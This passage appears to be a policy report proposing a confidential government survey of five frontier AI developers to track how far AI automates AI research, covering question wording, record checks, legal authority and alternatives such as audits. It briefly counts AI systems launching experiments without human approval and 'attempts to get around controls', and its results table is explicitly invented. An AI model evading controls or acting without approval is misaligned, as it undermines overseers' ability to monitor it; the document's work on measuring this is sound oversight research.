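A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and engineers would convert the figures for different chips to a common standard. Item 3 includes customers because, as Chan and colleagues point out, comparing internal use with customers' use helps separate automation from ordinary growth. For item 10, staff could tick boxes that Chan and colleagues suggest, such as one for cases where AI drafted the options or one for cases where managers adopted the AI's recommendation almost unchanged.

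**Exact wording.** Item 2 would read:

> What did your company spend on computing for AI research from 1 July to 30 September? Include rent, electricity, and depreciation on computers you own. If the same computers also served customers, divide their cost in proportion to the chip-hours each use took.

Without a common rule for valuing computing, a developer that runs experiments at night on chips its customers have left idle might count that computing as almost free. Some accountants would object that such a rule overstates the cost of research at that company, but it would treat all companies alike.

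Item 4 would read:

> From 1 July to 30 September, what percentage of the chip-hours your company used for experiments went to experiments that an AI system launched without a person's approval? Count an experiment as approved only if a person opened a description of it before it started.

The second sentence excludes a manager who approves 500 experiments with one click. The question asks about chip-hours because the percentage of all experiments could get close to 100 early and stop being informative. An AI system might launch thousands of tiny tests in a day, while people would probably keep control of the largest experiments for longest.

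Item 8 would read:

> Without AI tools, how many months would you have needed to do work worth as much to your company as the work you did last month? What is your best estimate, and what are the lowest and highest figures you find plausible?

The survey would ask about value as well as speed, as METR advises. The agency would draw 100 names at random from each developer's list of research staff and write to them directly. Employers would never see the answers, so staff would have less reason to give the ones their company wanted.

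The Census Bureau can compel answers, but its confidentiality law has no exception for firms that consent to publication. NCSES, the agency behind the business research statistics, could run the survey under CIPSEA, which is more flexible, but it would probably need a new law to make answers compulsory. The new law would also let NCSES staff inspect records. It would set fines for refusing to answer but not for wrong answers, because fining a company for a wrong answer would mean using its confidential form against it.

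Every quarter the agency would choose two of the five companies at random and check their answers against their records, so a company would have about a 13 percent chance of going a year without a check. For item 4, staff would draw 200 experiments from the company's records, with each experiment's chance of selection proportional to its size. The share of those 200 without a person's approval would directly estimate the correct answer. If the company had reported 30 percent and staff found 90 unapproved experiments, or 45 percent, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap, since the margin of error is about 7 points. The agency would correct the figure and find out how the company had calculated it.

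ARI would put broad categories in the law and leave the details to regulators. The illustrative survey would do the same, with definitions fixed for two years at a time. Before changing a definition, the agency would have to ask the old and new questions side by side for two quarters. California already has a formal process for revisiting definitions. According to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department collects views on the law's definitions from academics, industry and others, and sends its recommendations to the legislature.

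### What the agency would publish

The agency would publish results 60 days after each quarter, mostly as ranges. The figures in this example are invented.

| Five developers combined | Quarter 1 | Quarter 3 | Quarter 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing as a share of research spending | 70–80% | 70–80% | 80–90% |
| Share of research chip-hours for AI systems that help research staff | 5–10% | 5–10% | 10–20% |
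| Share of experiment chip-hours that AI launched without approval | 5–10% | 10–20% | 20–40% |
| Share of new research code that a person read | 40–80% | 40–80% | 20–40% |
| Fall in computing needed for a fixed score, over a year | 2–4 times | 2–4 times | 4–8 times |
| Value of work compared with no AI, staff median | 1.7 times | 1.9 times | 2.3 times |
| Attempts to get around controls, per million sessions | 10–20 | 10–20 | Withheld |

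The agency can publish the exact staff median because no developer knows how its own staff answered, so none can work out its rivals' answers. The agency would not explain why it had withheld the last figure. One possible reason is that nearly all the attempts came from a single company.

The share of experiments that AI launched without approval is the clearest evidence of automation here. It moved up two ranges in a year, so it rose at least from just under 10 percent to 20 percent, and may have risen eightfold. The share of chip-hours used by AI systems that help staff moved up only one range, which could mean a rise from 9.9 to 10.1 percent or a fourfold increase. Higher chip prices could have raised computing's share of spending, but they would not lead a company to let AI launch more experiments without approval, or its staff to read less of the new code.

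Readers could also roughly estimate the speed-up. Greenblatt's formula raises researchers' speed to the power 0.55. Applied to the staff medians, it implies that research was progressing about 1.3 times as fast as it would without AI in the first quarter and 1.6 times as fast in the fifth. This estimate treats value as speed and relies on people's judgement of their own work, which METR's trials give reason to doubt. The fall in computing needed to reach a fixed score is a useful cross-check because it shows whether methods are improving faster, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from AI.

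Readers could not tell from the combined figure whether one company had changed or all five had. Suppose the largest developer uses 60 percent of all experiment chip-hours and lets AI start half of that work without approval, while the other four companies approve every experiment. The combined figure is 30 percent, the same as if all five were at 30 percent. A simple average of the five companies' percentages would distinguish the two cases, because it would be 10 percent in the first and 30 percent in the second. But publishing it could also reveal to rivals that the largest developer was far ahead in letting AI run experiments without approval, so the agency might have to withhold it.

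### Would the figures be any good?

Publishing ranges largely answers the objection that five companies are too few for publication, and the agency could publish narrower ranges if the companies agreed. Some gaps are normal in official statistics. Goldschlag found that about 28 percent of the state-level figures from BTOS are missing for confidentiality reasons, even though the survey gets thousands of replies.

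Definitions are a harder problem. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring companies to report cyberattacks, and four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident, as the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes in its comments on OpenAI's plan. In AI, a definition could be out of date within a year of being settled. Toner and colleagues similarly note that a legal duty can lock in requirements that no longer fit. The survey would be less affected because most of its items record physical things, such as chip-hours or whether a person opened a file, though a term like "AI agent" is likely to become outdated sooner. If AI systems came to run research as one continuous process, there might be no separate experiments left to approve. The agency would then have to drop item 4, but the change would itself be an important finding.

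Companies might understate or overstate automation despite the promise of confidentiality, but checking their answers against records would catch some of the misleading ones. A company could relabel its unapproved experiments as training runs, so inspectors should draw their sample from all research computing. Staff answers would be the hardest to verify, because no record shows how long someone would have taken without AI.

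Compelling companies to answer could also make them more guarded. Toner and colleagues report that workshop participants with government experience spoke well of developers' willingness to share information informally, and warn that strict legal duties could give companies' lawyers more control over what they share. A survey that kept its answers from regulators should discourage informal sharing less than ARI's filings would, but it might still discourage some.

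Statistical agencies employ few people who could read a developer's logs, but they would not need many to survey five companies. If two people spent two weeks on each of the eight checks a year, the checks would take 32 weeks of one person's time, not much more than METR spent on Anthropic alone. Hiring people with these skills would be difficult because the developers want them too. The agency could borrow engineers from CAISI, which Fist and colleagues want to expand to 184 staff and at least $84 million a year. But those engineers could not use what they learned in the survey when they went back to testing models.

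### Would they help with safety?

A change on the first day of a quarter would appear in the statistics about five months later. That delay is much shorter than the two-year wait for the Annual Business Survey's AI results, but far too long for an emergency. The form could ask developers to forecast item 4 two quarters ahead, as BTOS asks firms about the next six months. Even so, the survey would serve to track trends, and governments would need ARI's four-day notices, or something like them, to warn of emergencies.

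The most serious objection to the survey is that a safety regulator could not see companies' answers, so it would need its own source of information. The AI Incident Reporting Act, introduced in June 2026, could provide one. According to Fist and colleagues, it would require companies to report an internal model that had shown, unprompted, that it could materially accelerate or automate AI research.

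The published ranges could still help the regulator. Suppose the five developers' compulsory reports said that AI launched about 10 percent of their experiments without approval, while the survey, using the same measure, published a range of 20 to 40 percent. At least one company must have given the two bodies different answers. The regulator would not know which, but it would have good reason to inspect all five. Companies would soon realise this and might make their answers match, so the comparison would probably work best in the first few quarters.

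An American survey would also leave out Chinese developers. Toner and colleagues suggest that the United States and its allies could use intelligence agencies to learn about foreign companies outside their jurisdiction, but statisticians could not treat those estimates like compulsory answers in an official statistic. Allied countries could ask the same questions, and OpenAI wants the network of national AI safety institutes to develop shared ways of measuring progress towards recursive self-improvement. If the countries' statistical agencies could legally pool their answers, the larger group of companies would make it easier to publish narrower ranges. China seems unlikely to join, so the statistic would cover only part of the frontier, and its title should make that clear.

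### Two alternatives

The cheapest alternative is to add a few questions to an existing survey. METR suggested using the business research survey to track spending on research automation, and Goldschlag wants questions about AI in the Annual Business Survey every year. The Annual Business Survey is compulsory, now includes the business research questions, and almost certainly covers every developer. The most useful addition would be a separate line for computing costs, which would let the Census Bureau calculate the capital share for every company that does research.

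Governments cannot use a questionnaire that also goes to drug companies and machine-tool makers to ask about experiments that AI launches on a computing cluster. They would collect the answers only once a year, publish them long afterwards, and not check them against engineering records. Adding a line for computing costs to that questionnaire would be useful whatever else governments do, but it cannot replace a survey of the developers.

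The other alternative is to leave the job to auditors or a safety institute, which is where policy is heading. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three bills in Congress that would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. It also reports that a White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Auditors could examine a company in far more depth than a questionnaire, and a regulator could act on what they found. If a government can have either a survey or this kind of oversight, but not both, oversight is clearly the better choice for preventing a catastrophe.

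Audits would not automatically produce a statistic. Auditors working for different companies may define an experiment or a human review differently, as developers do now. Under OpenAI's plan, assessors would send their findings to CAISI, which would use them to advise policymakers, but the plan does not include a regular public series. ARI's yearly report is closer to such a series.

The two approaches could share much of the work. CAISI could write the definitions, and auditors could check the figures for items 1 to 7. The regulator would then pass those figures to a statistical agency, which would publish them as ranges. The agency would send no data back, so the regulator would never see the confidential answers the agency collects itself. The agency would need to survey only research staff and ask companies only about things they have no duty to report.
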